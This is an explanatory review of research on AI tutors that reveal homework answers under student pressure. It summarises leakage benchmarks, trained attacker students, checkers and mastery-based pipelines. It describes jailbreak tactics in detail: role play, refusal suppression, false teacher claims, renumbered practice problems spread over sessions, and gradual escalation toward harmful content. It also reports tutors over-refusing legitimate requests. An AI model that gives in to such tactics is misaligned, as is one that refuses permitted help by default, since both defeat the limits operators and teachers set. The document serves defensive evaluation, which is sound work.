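*From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) describes TutorRL, a tutor that learned by trial and error in complete conversations with a simulated student. Its developers rewarded it when the student could solve the problem afterwards and when its teaching followed sound principles. These aims conflict because a tutor can raise the student's success rate by giving away the solution.

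The table shows leakage for all six tutors under three kinds of attacker. The last column shows the average number of turns before the tutor leaked the answer in response to the ready-written messages. The next part explains the two simulated students.

| Tutor | Ready-written messages | Prompted student | Fine-tuned student | Turns before leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 75% | 14% | 82% | 5.5 |
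| TutorRL-7B | 75% | 17% | 83% | 7.8 |
| MathDial-SFT | 67% | 40% | 70% | 5.9 |
| SocraticLM | 64% | 34% | 70% | 2.3 |
| Qwen-32B | 46% | 4% | 70% | 10.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 10% | 34% | 8.9 |

The clearest comparison is between TutorRL-7B and Qwen-7B, the model it was trained from. TutorRL-7B gave up the answer about two turns later than Qwen-7B, but about as often. This is probably because developers usually train and evaluate such tutors with cooperative students, so the tutors get little practice at resisting pressure.

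Shao and colleagues retested two of these tutors with direct requests. On mathematics, SocraticLM failed in 89% of conversations, after 2.4 turns on average, and TutorRL-7B failed in 42%. Qwen3-8B, which was only prompted to teach by asking questions, failed in 68%. TutorRL-7B looks better in this test, but its training may not explain the gap, because it is built on a different model from Qwen3-8B.

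Their own method trains Qwen3-8B on pairs of replies to the same conversation, teaching it to prefer the reply that keeps guiding the student over the one that gives in. Conversations in which the tutor gives in early get extra weight. A second part of the training acts on the model's internal activity, which in their measurements had begun to shift towards the pattern of a failed reply before the tutor visibly gave in. This part penalises the model if its internal states for good and failed replies move closer together. Against persistent students, the resulting tutor failed in 32% of mathematics conversations, and it refused 2% of legitimate requests. That is the best result in their comparison, but the tutor is still far from reliable.

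### Why a weak attacker makes a tutor look safe

Ready-written messages don respond to what the tutor says, so to get a more realistic student, Zhao and colleagues told Qwen-7B to play one who chooses among tactics and adapts to each reply. This simulated student got the answer from Qwen-32B in only 4% of conversations, compared with 46% for the ready-written messages, although it should have been the stronger attack.

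In 75% of conversations with Qwen-32B as the tutor, the simulated student followed the tutor's hints and stated the correct answer itself, which ended the conversation. The researchers had given the student model the answer and told it not to say it, so it may sometimes have just repeated what it was given. But it stated the answer more often on easy problems. With Qwen-7B as the tutor, it did so in 78% of conversations in the easiest band of problems and 47% in the hardest, which is more consistent with solving the problem than with repeating the answer.

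The low figure is only partly due to the student model ending conversations early by giving the answer itself. Excluding those conversations, Qwen-32B leaked the answer in about one in six. The student model was also bad at persuasion and tended to go back to cooperating. Having it reason before each message raised Qwen-32B's leakage to 9%, and adding a second model to remove the answer from the student model's drafts raised it to 13%.

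The team then fine-tuned the attacker, Qwen-7B, by training it further on example conversations. They generated these conversations on 1,000 GSM8K problems, between a simulated tutor and a student whose attacks were written in advance, with a technique picked at random for each turn. Qwen-7B learned to imitate the student. When Qwen-32B was the tutor, the fine-tuned student gave the answer itself in only 3% of conversations and got the tutor to reveal it in 70%.

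The same tutor had leakage rates of 4% and 70%, so a supplier's low rate means little unless the supplier also reports how often the simulated student solved the problem or stopped trying. Leakage also depended on the attacker's training: for Qwen-32B, it was 24% when the researchers trained the attacker only on demands, emotional threats and wrong answers, and 74% when they trained it only on the three persuasive techniques.

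Llama-3.1-8B is an exception. The fine-tuned student got the answer from it in 34% of conversations, compared with 40% for ready-written messages. The most effective attack, at 52%, used messages that a model had written in advance for each problem. It therefore makes sense to run several kinds of attacker and report the tutor's worst result.

The fine-tuned student had trained only on mathematics, but it did at least as well in other subjects. With Qwen-7B as the tutor, it got the answer in 88% of conversations about multiple-choice questions in philosophy, law, economics and health, and in 88% of conversations about programming tasks. In programming, the tutor often began with guidance, then gave outlines and fragments of code, and eventually combined them into a complete program.

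### GPT-5 and later models

Zhao and colleagues also set the fine-tuned student against GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. GPT-5 leaked the answer on 11 of the 240 problems (4.58%), after 5.1 turns on average. With a sample of this size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 8%.

Size alone doesn't explain GPT-5's resistance, since Qwen2.5-72B, which is more than twice the size of Qwen-32B, leaked the answer in 80% of conversations. GPT-5 normally reasons before it replies, and this may have helped, because a similar step helped the smaller tutors a great deal.

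Other strong models from 2025 did much worse than GPT-5 on another team's benchmark, *SHAPE*, which measured how far each model's safety score fell under the worse of two jailbreaks designed to extract answers. GPT-5 lost 17 points, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 70 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 95. SocraticLM lost only 3, but that doesn't show it was good at withholding answers to begin with, because each loss is measured from the model's own starting score.

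None of these tests gives a leakage rate for a tutor built on a model released in 2026. Shao and colleagues list one such model, Qwen3.6-27B, among their tutors but report no result for it. A school considering a tutor built on a current model can't assume that it behaves like GPT-5, or that a supplier's test result still applies after the supplier changes the model.

### A private reasoning step and a checker

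Zhao and colleagues tested two defences that need no training.

The private reasoning step changes only the tutor's instructions, which now require two labelled fields. In the first, the tutor explains how to guide the student without revealing the answer, and in the second it writes its message. The application sends only the second field to the student. The step probably works because, when the tutor starts its message, the most recent text in its input is its own plan to withhold the answer, and the student's plea is further back.

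The other defence is the design mentioned earlier, in which a second model checks the tutor's draft for the answer and a third rewrites the draft if necessary. This adds at least one model call for each reply the second model checks, and another for each reply the third rewrites.

The table shows leakage under attack by the fine-tuned student.

| Tutor and task | Prompt only | Checker and rewriter | Private reasoning |
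|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 34% | 6% | 3% |
| Qwen-32B, mathematics | 70% | 4% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 80% | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen-7B, mathematics | 82% | 61% | 38% |
| Qwen-7B, multiple choice | 88% | 61% | 10% |
| Qwen-7B, programming | 88% | Not reported | 41% |

Both defences did well on three of the four models. On Qwen-7B, the reasoning step still left 38% leakage in mathematics and 41% in programming, and the checker did worse. The researchers attribute this to each defence's dependence on the model's ability to reason about a reply or repair one. They also say that the checker is the same judge that scores the test, so any leak it misses would pass the defence and go uncounted. Most of the leaks remaining in the table are therefore presumably drafts that the checker caught but the rewriter failed to fix.

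Shao and colleagues got a smaller benefit from a filter that makes the tutor retry when a judge rejects its reply. In mathematics, it lowered the failure rate from 68% to 45%, but refusals of legitimate requests rose from 6% to 10% of conversations.

A tutor can withhold answers without helping anyone, as the novice human tutors showed, and Zhao and colleagues left the quality of hints to future work. Pisan's *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) tested whether a programming tutor in use at the University of Washington Bothell withheld answers and whether it still helped students. Scripted honest students asked for help with their code, and scripted attackers tried to get solutions. In the first run, the checker sent back 43% of the replies to honest students. Some of those replies exceeded the limit on help, but the limit was too low for someone with a bug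 to fix. Pisan raised it for students who show their code, and after several more repairs the checker sent back none of the replies to honest students.

His checker receives the draft, the rules for that turn and the course material the tutor retrieved. Unlike the checker above, it never receives the student's message, a restriction worth copying because it stops students from addressing the checker directly. Before the checker runs, ordinary code removes anything that looks like a solution program.

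### What counts as giving the answer away

Digit matching can miss an answer that the tutor spells out in words or writes in another form, such as a fraction in place of a decimal. The judging model cannot correct these misses because it receives only the replies that the first stage flags. In real logs, Pisan found that someone had persuaded a model to encode the solution so that it no longer looked like code. His filter now decodes such text, but it still misses a solution that the tutor describes in plain prose or splits between several blocks of code.

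The larger problem is that a tutor can do nearly all the work without stating the answer. In one conversation that Zhao and colleagues print, the tutor works out every intermediate value, writes 8 + 20 + 32 and asks the student to add the numbers. The test doesn't count a leak until the next reply, which contains 60. GPT-5 once told a student the answer lay between 9 and 11, and the researchers didn't count that either. For programming, they ran the tutor's code against official test cases, so a program with one line missing would have counted as guidance.

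Other researchers use a stricter definition of giving away the answer. *SafeTutors* (2026) scores revealing a key intermediate step as giving away the answer. *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* (2026) also counts hints so narrow that the student no longer has to construct the key step. Pisan uses eight levels of help, from encouragement to a full solution, and counts any reply above the permitted level as a failure. When only the lower levels are permitted, a tutor fails if it names the exact bug in a student's program.

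The narrow definition, which counts only the final answer as a leak, is easier to apply consistently, and this helps when comparing models. But it misses cases where the tutor supplies the decisive steps and leaves the student only three numbers to add. A tester could count final answers and decisive steps separately. If the tutor is meant to release answers once a student has shown mastery, the test also needs a rule for which disclosures are allowed.

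With a wider definition of failure, the result depends more on who is judging. Shao and colleagues count as failures near-complete solutions, replies without a guiding question, uncorrected misconceptions and abandoning the tutor's role. They had four models and three human experts judge one tutor.

| Judge | Conversations counted as failures |
|---|---|
| Human experts | 35.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 36.0% |
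| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 87.0% |

GPT-5.1 was chosen as the judge because it came closest to the experts. Its total number of failures matches theirs well, but two judges can count the same number of failures and still disagree about which conversations failed. Before relying on a judge, a tester should compare its verdict with a person's on each conversation.

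A model judging a tutor also needs the relevant course material. Pisan at first found that his tutor stayed within its limits on only 54% of turns. About half of the apparent violations were false, because the judge hadn't received the course material and marked accurate citations as unsupported claims. The corrected figure was about 77%.

How often a tutor seems to give up the answer also depends on whether turns or conversations are counted. *SocraticRepair* (2026) compared GPT-4o with a tutor trained to help students debug programs. GPT-4o gave the solution too early in 7.4% of its turns and 33.3% of its conversations, while the trained tutor did so in 1.9% of turns and 12.6% of conversations. GPT-4o's rate was about four times the trained tutor's by turn but less than three times by conversation, partly because the trained tutor's conversations were longer. The share of conversations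 is the more useful figure because a student needs the solution only once.

### Answer keys, turn limits and new sessions

A tester has to decide whether to give the tutor the solution. Zhao and colleagues supplied it, which makes the test harder and the results clearer. A tutor without the solution may give a wrong answer, and digit matching would then record no leak even though the tutor tried to give the answer away. The test should match the real product, so a tutor that has the solution when students use it should also have it in the test.

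Tutors also leak answers when they don't have the answer key. In *Leaks by Installments*, Muttineni, Narayan and David (2026) tested two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-3.5-mini, on four-step word problems. The models were told to withhold final answers and weren't given the key. When a simulated student falsely claimed to be a teacher or to have already finished the problem, the models gave the correct answer in 67% and 75% of attempts.

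The turn limit matters because some tutors give up the answer only after many turns. In the conversations where Qwen-32B leaked the answer under the fine-tuned attack, it did so after 10.8 turns on average. A test that stopped after five turns would have missed many of these leaks. Shao and colleagues allowed 16 turns, which is a sensible minimum for homework help, where a student may have all evening to keep asking.

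Testing a tutor in one conversation, even a long one, is not enough if the student can start another. Muttineni and colleagues studied students who spread their requests over several sessions. One tactic is to ask for a different intermediate step each time, and another is to request a full worked solution to a practice problem that differs from the homework only in its numbers. Suppose the homework requires the student to multiply each of two speeds by its travel time, add the distances and multiply the total by a fare rate. The practice solution shows all four steps, so the student only has to substitute the homework's numbers.

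The team tried two kinds of checker on these renumbered problems. One looked for the final answer in each reply, and the other added up everything revealed in the session. Both stopped every false claim to be a teacher or to have finished, but neither stopped any renumbered problem that had worked without a checker. Leakage stayed at 58% for Qwen2.5-3B and 100% for Phi-3.5-mini because the replies contained none of the homework's own values.

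Their solution is a record for each student that lasts between sessions. It stores the homework as a chain of steps, then estimates which steps the student could now work out:

*C* = *D* ∪ {*v* : *t*(*v*) ∈ *M* and parents(*v*) ⊆ *C*}

*D* is the set of values the tutor has disclosed, and *M* is the set of operations it has demonstrated, such as multiplication or taking a percentage. A step *v* joins the derivable set *C* if the tutor has demonstrated the step's type of operation, *t*(*v*), and the student can already derive the steps it depends on, parents(*v*). The system withholds a reply that would bring the final answer into *C* or make more than half of the steps derivable, not counting steps the student has already done correctly.

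This cut leakage through renumbered problems to 8% and 18%, and scripted honest students still completed 98% of their problems. Most of the remaining leaks occurred when the system failed to detect that two problems had the same structure. When students asked for one step per session, the record did no better than a checker that kept no information between sessions. The test covered only 60 problems made from six templates, and essays, proofs and longer programs would need their own versions of it.

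The renumbered problem may not be an attack at all. Worked examples are an ordinary way to teach, and Pisan's ladder allows one on a different problem at the sixth of its eight levels. A student who applies the method to new numbers gets some practice, but if the example matches the homework step for step, that practice is mostly arithmetic. The teacher has to decide how similar an example can be to the homework before the test counts it as a leak.

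### Adapting the attack and repeating the test

The results for renumbered problems also show why the attacker in a test should know about the defence. The simplest checker would have looked perfect if it had been tested only with false claims and demands for the answer.

Zhao and colleagues adapted their attacker only slightly to the defences. It learned by imitation from conversations with a tutor that used the private reasoning step, but it got no reward for success, and the team did not retrain it against either defence. The 3% and 4% leakage rates for Qwen-32B therefore come from an attacker that had not been trained to beat those defences. Students who share what works would put more pressure on them. A stricter test would give the attacker a description of the defence, let it revise its approach over several rounds, and then measure leakage on new problems.

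The same caution applies to a developer who repairs a tutor after each test. Pisan's tutor eventually stayed within its limits on 100% of turns, but he had been repairing it based on tests with the same scripted students. Saving some attacks for a final test would show whether the repairs also work against new ones.

His runs were also short, at about two dozen turns each. If a tester sees no leaks in *n* independent trials, the true leakage rate could still be as high as

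1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

at the usual 95% level of confidence. For 24 trials that is about 12%, and for 240 it is about 1.2%.

Repeating the same attack is also worthwhile, because a single refusal is weak evidence that the tutor will refuse the next student who asks. *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026) studied cybersecurity students using a tutor that taught by asking questions, and found that similar requests sometimes got a solution and sometimes only guidance.

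## Deciding when a student may have a direct answer

The leakage tests count every disclosed answer as a failure, but some students should get one. A student who can already multiply matrices may want a product checked, or may want to skip a routine calculation in the middle of a harder problem. If the tutor replies with leading questions, she wastes time she could have spent on something she doesn't know.

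*SHAPE*, the 2026 benchmark from New York University Shanghai, bases the decision to give a direct answer on what the student knows. It treats checking a result and skipping mastered steps as legitimate reasons to ask for an answer. The same request can therefore be reasonable from one student and a pedagogical jailbreak from another.

### The mastery rule

The rule needs a map of the subject. In *SHAPE* this is a graph of concepts, with an arrow from each concept to those that build directly on it. For a question *q*, Req(*q*) is the set of concepts that the solution uses, plus everything those concepts depend on. The student's record, *s*, is the set of concepts she has mastered. The decision is then

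g(*q*, *s*) = 1 if Req(*q*) ⊆ *s*, and 0 otherwise

The tutor may answer directly only when g is 1, so a single missing concept is enough to rule out a direct answer.

When g is 0, the tutor must choose what to teach from the missing concepts whose immediate prerequisites the student has already mastered. SHAPE calls these concepts the teaching frontier. A good reply teaches at least one of them, doesn't reteach mastered concepts, and stays within Req(*q*).

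Suppose the question asks for the projection of the vector (3, 4) onto (2, 0), which is the part of the first vector that lies along the second. The solution uses three concepts:

- **Dot product:** multiply matching entries and add, so 3 × 2 + 4 × 0 = 6.
- **Length:** take the square root of a vector's dot product with itself, which for (2, 0) is √4 = 2.
- **Projection:** divide the dot product by the squared length and multiply the second vector by the result, so 6/4 × (2, 0) = (3, 0).

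Length depends on the dot product, and projection depends on both.

| The student has mastered | g | What the tutor should do |
|---|---|---|
| None of them | 0 | Teach the dot product |
| Dot product | 0 | Teach length |
| Dot product and length | 0 | Teach projection |
| All three | 1 | Give the answer, (3, 0) |

A student who knows only the dot product has yet to learn length and projection. The tutor should teach length first, because the student can't follow the projection formula without it.

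One objection is that a student may know every concept but be unable to combine them. She may have passed separate exercises on all three and still not see that this problem calls for them. Under the rule, she would get the answer and miss the practice she needed. An operator could deal with this by adding "solving multi-step projection problems" to the graph as a separate concept.

The rule is also based only on learning and leaves out marks. If the question is part of a graded assignment, a tutor should withhold the answer even from a student who has mastered the material, since her classmates have to work it out themselves.

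SHAPE acknowledges other simplifications. The record treats mastery as all or nothing and isn't updated as the student learns or forgets. Prerequisites also suit linear algebra better than a subject like philosophy, where ideas are often related without one depending on another.

### How SHAPE tests the rule

The team built a graph of 211 linear algebra concepts by hand. They took 1,786 questions from Big-Math, a public collection of mathematics problems, keeping those that Llama-3.1-8B solved between 20% and 80% of the time. For each question, they listed the possible combinations of mastered and missing concepts among those the solution uses directly. Each "student" is just one of these combinations. They removed any in which the student knew a concept but not its prerequisites, which left 9,087 student-question pairs. The experiments used a random sample of 200 pairs.

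The benchmark has three measures:

- **Safety** is the share of students with a missing concept from whom the tutor withheld the solution.
- **Helpfulness** is the share of students with no missing concept to whom the tutor gave a solution, whether or not it was correct.
- **Pedagogy** is the share of replies withholding the solution that also targeted a missing concept.

GPT-5 scored the replies, with some manual checking. It was also one of the models tested, so the scores it gave its own replies deserve a little extra caution.

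The tutor's prompt listed which concepts the student had and hadn't mastered and instructed the models to give direct answers only for mastered material, so they had the information they needed to follow the rule.

The team then added one of two jailbreaks to the student's question. Refusal suppression forbids the model from replying as a tutor normally would, with a refusal, a partial hint or a question back to the student. Role play gives the model a new identity whose only job is to produce final answers, with an invented penalty for explaining anything. The role-play message also presents the user as a mathematics teacher who already knows the material, so the test can't show which part of the message affected the reply. Each test had only one message and one reply, whereas in the leakage tests the student could keep pressing for the answer.

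| Model | Helpfulness, no attack | Safety, no attack | Safety, refusal suppression | Safety, role play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 91% | 90% | 74% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39% | 98% | 92% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 94% | 32% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 18% | 100% | 79% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98% | 99% | 17% | 4% |
| SocraticLM-8B | 98% | 5% | 6% | 2% |
| Qwen3-80B | 1% | 99% | 0% | 0% |

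All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

Without an attack, Qwen3-80B looks very safe, but it was in effect applying a blanket ban on solutions, giving one to only 1% of the students who were entitled to it. SocraticLM gave nearly everyone a solution, which explains why the attacks lowered its safety score so little.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 are the more worrying cases. Both followed the rule well in both directions until someone attacked them.

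Helpfulness often rises under attack, but only because the model stops distinguishing between students. Qwen3-80B went from answering 1% of the fully prepared students to answering all of them, along with almost everyone else. Under role play, only 57% of its answers to prepared students were correct, compared with 98% of GPT-5's.

Pedagogy scores can also be misleading because they cover only the replies that withheld the solution. Under role play, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite withheld the solution in 12% of its replies and scored 87% on pedagogy in those, so only about 11% of students with a missing concept got useful teaching.

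### Why encoded attacks failed

SHAPE also tested hiding the request in Base64, a standard encoding that rewrites text as letters, digits and a few symbols. Safety scores stayed within a few points of their levels without an attack, at 89% for GPT-5, 90% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 98% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The SHAPE team explains this with a distinction from earlier research by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt. Some jailbreaks exploit mismatched generalisation, which means that the model can read a kind of input, such as encoded text, that its safety training didn't cover. Others, including role play and refusal suppression, exploit competing objectives by setting something the model has learned to do, such as following instructions, against a restriction. The team thinks that developers' general safety training already deals with encoded requests, but that it concentrates on things like toxic content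 and does little to support a rule against solving homework.

There may also be a simpler reason. Encoding a question helps an attacker when its words would trigger a refusal, but nothing in a linear algebra question looks dangerous. The tutor withholds the answer because of who is asking, and encoding the question doesn't change that. Encoding the reply, however, can get a solution past a filter that looks for code, as Pisan found.

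Some of the team's other attacks did work. Claude Opus 4.5 did worst when the attack restricted how it could reply, such as by limiting length and banning clarifying questions. Those restrictions cut its safety to 6%. Emotional pressure cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's safety to 39%.

### Checking mastery before writing the reply

In the tests above, the model had to apply the rule and resist the student in the same reply. The SHAPE team's alternative moves the decision into ordinary code:

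1. A model breaks the question into between one and six steps and matches each step to a concept from a fixed list.
2. A script compares those concepts with the student's record.
3. If nothing is missing, a model writes a direct answer. If something is missing, a model with tutoring instructions asks about the missing concepts instead.

A student can't argue with the script, because it only compares two lists. The next table shows each model's safety under whichever of the two main attacks worked better.

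| Model | Prompt only | With the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24% | 92% |
| Qwen3-80B | 0% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 12% | 91% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66% | 89% |
| GPT-5 | 74% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% | 39% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2% | 7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 1% |

The pipeline also fixed the blanket refusals. Without an attack, every model, including Qwen3-80B, now gave a solution to every student entitled to one. The pipeline used about 20% more tokens per exchange than the prompt alone (1,135 compared with 943), a small increase relative to most of these gains.

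Some models became less safe when nobody was attacking. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 99% to 92%, and GPT-5 nano fell from 93% to 77%. This is probably because the model sometimes leaves out a concept that the student lacks in the first step, so the script finds nothing missing and allows a direct answer. Judging from the percentages, the pipeline test probably had only about 142 students with a missing concept, so differences of a few points may be chance.

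The small Qwen models failed under attack, although Qwen3-8B could carry out the steps, since it withheld the solution 87% of the time when no one attacked it. The team deliberately passed the jailbreak text to every model in the pipeline, so that any benefit would not come from cleaning up the input. The attack could therefore corrupt the list of concepts, or it could make the tutoring model write out the solution even when the script's output was to withhold it. The team suspects that these models are too weak at following instructions for the pipeline to help much.

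An operator can reduce both risks. For set homework, the teacher or publisher can list the concepts for each question in advance, so the student's message can't influence the list. An output checker like those in the leakage tests could then catch a tutoring reply that contains the solution.

### What happens if the record is false

*SHAPE* assumes that the record is accurate. A real tutor has to obtain the record, and a student who wants answers has a reason to interfere with it.

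The simplest attack is to lie in the chat. When students in *SHAPE* falsely claimed to have mastered the missing concepts, Gemini 2.5 Flash's safety score fell from 94% to 74%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell only from 99% to 98% and Claude Opus 4.5's hardly changed. GPT-5 scored 92%, but it is unclear whether that was a fall, because the paper gives its score without an attack as 91% in one place and 100% in another. In Muttineni and colleagues' tests, much smaller models gave the answer to most students who made similar claims. The *SHAPE* prompt listed what the student didn't know, which may have helped its models resist the lie.

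The team tested these claims only on the version without the pipeline. In the pipeline, a claim in the chat shouldn't matter much, because the script reads the stored record. But this holds only if the tutor can't edit the record. If the operator lets the model mark a concept as mastered whenever a student sounds confident, a student can still get a direct answer by lying.

The more serious risk is a false record that the system accepts. A student might change the record with a stolen staff login, have a friend do her practice exercises, or copy the answers from another chatbot. In the projection example, a student who has mastered only the dot product could copy the answers to the exercises on length and projection. The record would then show that she had mastered all three concepts, and the tutor would start giving her direct answers.

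The benchmark's safety score uses the same record as the script, so it would count a direct answer to this student as correct behaviour. A tutor could score 100% for safety while giving answers to everyone who had cheated on the practice.

If a student gets an answer out of the tutor and submits it as her own work, the system may record it as evidence of mastery, which makes the next answer easier to get.

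### How students gamed earlier tutoring software

Students were doing something similar, called "gaming the system", long before language models. They got correct answers and moved forward by exploiting how the software responded, without thinking about the material. According to Baker's *Gaming the System*, researchers first reported this in 1973, among students taking a computer-based course by teletype.

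Hint abuse is common. Many tutoring programs offer a series of increasingly specific hints, ending with exactly what to do. LearnLab's *Help abuse* describes students clicking through the earlier hints too fast to read them and then copying the last one. Students also try answers in order until the software accepts one.

For *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (2004), Baker, Corbett and colleagues watched 70 students aged about 12 to 14 using a mathematics program called a Cognitive Tutor. Observers looked at one student at a time for 20 seconds and recorded what the student was doing. Students spent only 3% of the time gaming the system, but 24% of them did it at least once. In a 2008 article, *Why Students Engage in "Gaming the System" Behavior in Interactive Learning Environments*, Baker and other colleagues put the share of students who game the system at 10–40% across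 the systems studied.

The eight students who gamed most often scored 44% on the final test. Students who never gamed scored 78%, but they knew much more at the start. The 24 non-gamers who started with similarly low scores are a fairer comparison, and they averaged 68%. With only eight frequent gamers, this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10). The study was observational, so it can't show that gaming caused the lower scores. Baker and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that struggling students may game exactly the steps they find hardest.

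Boredom seems a less likely explanation, since the students who often gamed the system spent about as much time on other distractions as everyone else. An AI tutor that treats these students simply as cheats may therefore punish those who most need help.

The program measured mastery of a skill by whether a student got it right on the first try, so trying every option didn't count. But it eventually ran out of new problems and repeated old ones, and teachers sometimes moved students on so they wouldn't fall too far behind. A patient student could therefore reach the next lesson without learning anything.

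### Corrupting the estimate of what a student knows

Many adaptive learning systems fill in the record with knowledge tracing, which estimates what a student knows from her right and wrong answers. The SHAPE paper suggests connecting knowledge tracing to its pipeline so the record can change as the student learns. This would make the record more realistic but also let students influence it through their answers.

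Bayesian knowledge tracing, a standard method, shows how quickly copied answers can add up. It keeps an estimate *L* of the probability that the student knows a skill. It also uses the probability *S* that she slips and gets a question wrong despite knowing the skill, the probability *G* that she guesses correctly without knowing it, and the probability *T* that she learns it from one question. After a correct answer, the estimate becomes

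*L*′ = *L*(1 − *S*) / [*L*(1 − *S*) + (1 − *L*)*G*]

and the method then adds (1 − *L*′)*T* to allow for learning.

Suppose *L* starts at 30%, *S* and *T* are each 10%, and *G* is 20%. One correct answer raises the estimate to 69%, a second to 92%, and a third to 98%. If the system counts 95% as mastery, three copied answers are enough. The formula allows for lucky guesses, but it has no term for a student who copies and is right nearly every time.

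In *Measuring the Impact of Student Gaming Behaviors on Learner Modeling*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) treated gaming as data poisoning and tested how it affects knowledge tracing. They used records from 1,709 middle-school students and 59 high-school students in the United States. They added simulated gaming to the training data at rates of 5%, 25% and 50%, trained three kinds of model on it, and tested them on clean data. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen correct response above a randomly chosen wrong one.

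| Simulated behaviour | How the team simulated it | Average change in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | Changed correct answers to wrong ones | −15.2% |
| Hint abuse | Added rapid hint requests, some followed by a correct answer | −1.8% (middle-school data only) |
| Trying answers in order | Added wrong answers followed by a correct one | About 0% |

AUC can make hint abuse look almost harmless because it measures how well the model predicts answers across all the students in the test data. A student who wants direct answers only needs the estimate to be wrong about her. Liu and colleagues warn that a system may judge students who abuse hints to have mastered a concept and give them material that is too hard. They didn't measure how often this happens, which is what an operator using the mastery rule would most want to know, and they leave the effect on estimates of mastery to future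 work.

Random guessing damaged the models more, but it wouldn't help this student, because wrong answers make her look less knowledgeable. It would harm other students, whose estimates come from a model trained on bad data. The largest drop, 28%, came from the simulation with the most poisoning, 50%, which is probably far more gaming than a normal class produces.

*Enhancing Knowledge Tracing via Adversarial Training* (2021) trained a model on both its original inputs and slightly altered versions of them, which made it more accurate and more robust to such alterations. This doesn't solve the problem of copied answers, because the model receives the same input whether a student copied a correct answer or knew the material.

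### Making the record harder to fake

The time a student takes to answer can reveal some gaming. The models that Liu and colleagues tested used only the student, the skill and whether the answer was right, so they treated a correct answer half a second after the last hint the same as one after five minutes of work. A separate detector can use timing and hint requests. Baker, Corbett and Koedinger built one in 2004 that could identify gaming associated with poor learning. Liu and colleagues suggest detectors that look for unusual patterns without human-labelled examples, though they haven't tested this and expect some false alarms at first. None of these methods will catch a student who copies from another chatbot and waits a minute before typing.

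Operators can also change what counts as evidence of mastery. A correct answer given after the final hint shouldn't count, and answers from supervised classwork should count more than answers from homework. Operators also shouldn't simply lock out students who game the exercises. *Adapting to When Students Game an Intelligent Tutoring System* (2006) describes a program that gave such students extra exercises on the material they had skipped, and students who used it gamed less. Extra exercises would also give an AI tutor new evidence about the concepts where its record of the student's knowledge is least reliable.

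Another option is to ask the student two new questions on the required concepts before giving a direct answer. With the slip and guess rates above, and if the two results are independent, a student who knows a concept has an 81% chance of getting both right, while one who is guessing has a 4% chance. This would also help a student whose record is out of date because she learned the material elsewhere. But these figures assume that she is working alone. If she can put the questions into another chatbot, she will probably pass whether or not she knows the concepts, so the check is only much use in a supervised classroom.

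## Testing whether a tutor can be led into harmful content

Some output would be unacceptable from any chatbot, such as abuse, content dangerous to a minor (like advice to a 13-year-old on hiding an eating disorder), or help with serious misconduct like inventing data for a report. A tutor should refuse to produce it however well the student knows the material, whereas it may give a direct answer to a projection problem once the student has mastered projections. Developers' general safety training also supports the ban on harmful output, but not a rule against giving answers.

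The two kinds of failure overlap in cases of academic misconduct. Writing a complete essay for a student to hand in is an ordinary task for a general chatbot, but a request for one is a pedagogical jailbreak when made to a tutor. A tester should count such cases separately, because a tutor that writes essays on request may still refuse to discuss weapons. A tutor can also fail a student in distress without writing anything harmful, if it doesn't direct her to someone who can help.

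### How a harmful request comes to look like coursework

Schools teach about poisons, propaganda and drugs, so a tutor can't refuse these topics outright. A student who asks about dangerous chemicals may be making a lab safety poster. An attacker can likewise ask for forbidden material as part of a safety lesson, a short story or an analysis of extremist writing. The instruction to help with coursework then conflicts with the tutor's safety training.

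A harmful request is harder to detect when the attacker builds up to it gradually. The attacker starts with a question any student might ask and moves slightly closer to the harmful request with each message. By the time the request is harmful, most of the model's input is a friendly lesson, and a filter that checks each message alone may find nothing unusual. According to Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts*, OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards become less reliable as a conversation gets longer.

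*Mitigating Trojanized Prompt Chains in Educational LLM Use Cases* (Charles, Curry and Charles, 2025) combined the two methods in 500 trials on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each trial was a conversation of three or four turns. In some, a simulated child asked innocent-sounding moral questions about something dangerous, and in others the student asked for satire, metaphor or fiction. The table pools results for both models and both framings.

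| Risk level of the request | Trials | Unsafe reply | Moderation triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 196 | 0% | 0% |
| Medium | 150 | 15% | 15% |
| High | 154 | 46% | 23% |

The two models' rates on high-risk requests, 47% and 45%, did not differ significantly in the paper's statistical test, although the paper describes GPT-4 as more vulnerable.

A bigger problem is that the researchers' examples of unsafe replies include a warning not to mix two household cleaners, which is standard safety advice, and the opening of a mild satire about a country that bans thinking. If many of the other replies counted as unsafe were like these, 46% is much too high. The researchers also didn't make the same requests without the classroom framing, so the trials can't show how much that framing helped.

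In 2025, researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, tested a released product by posing as vulnerable 13-year-olds on ChatGPT. They judged its replies dangerous in over half of 1,200 conversations. Mediafax's *ChatGPT interacționează periculos cu adolescenții, cercetătorii sunt alarmați* reports that they easily got around refusals by saying the information was for a presentation or a friend. The test took place before OpenAI introduced the teen safeguards discussed below.

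### Giving the tutor bad instructions

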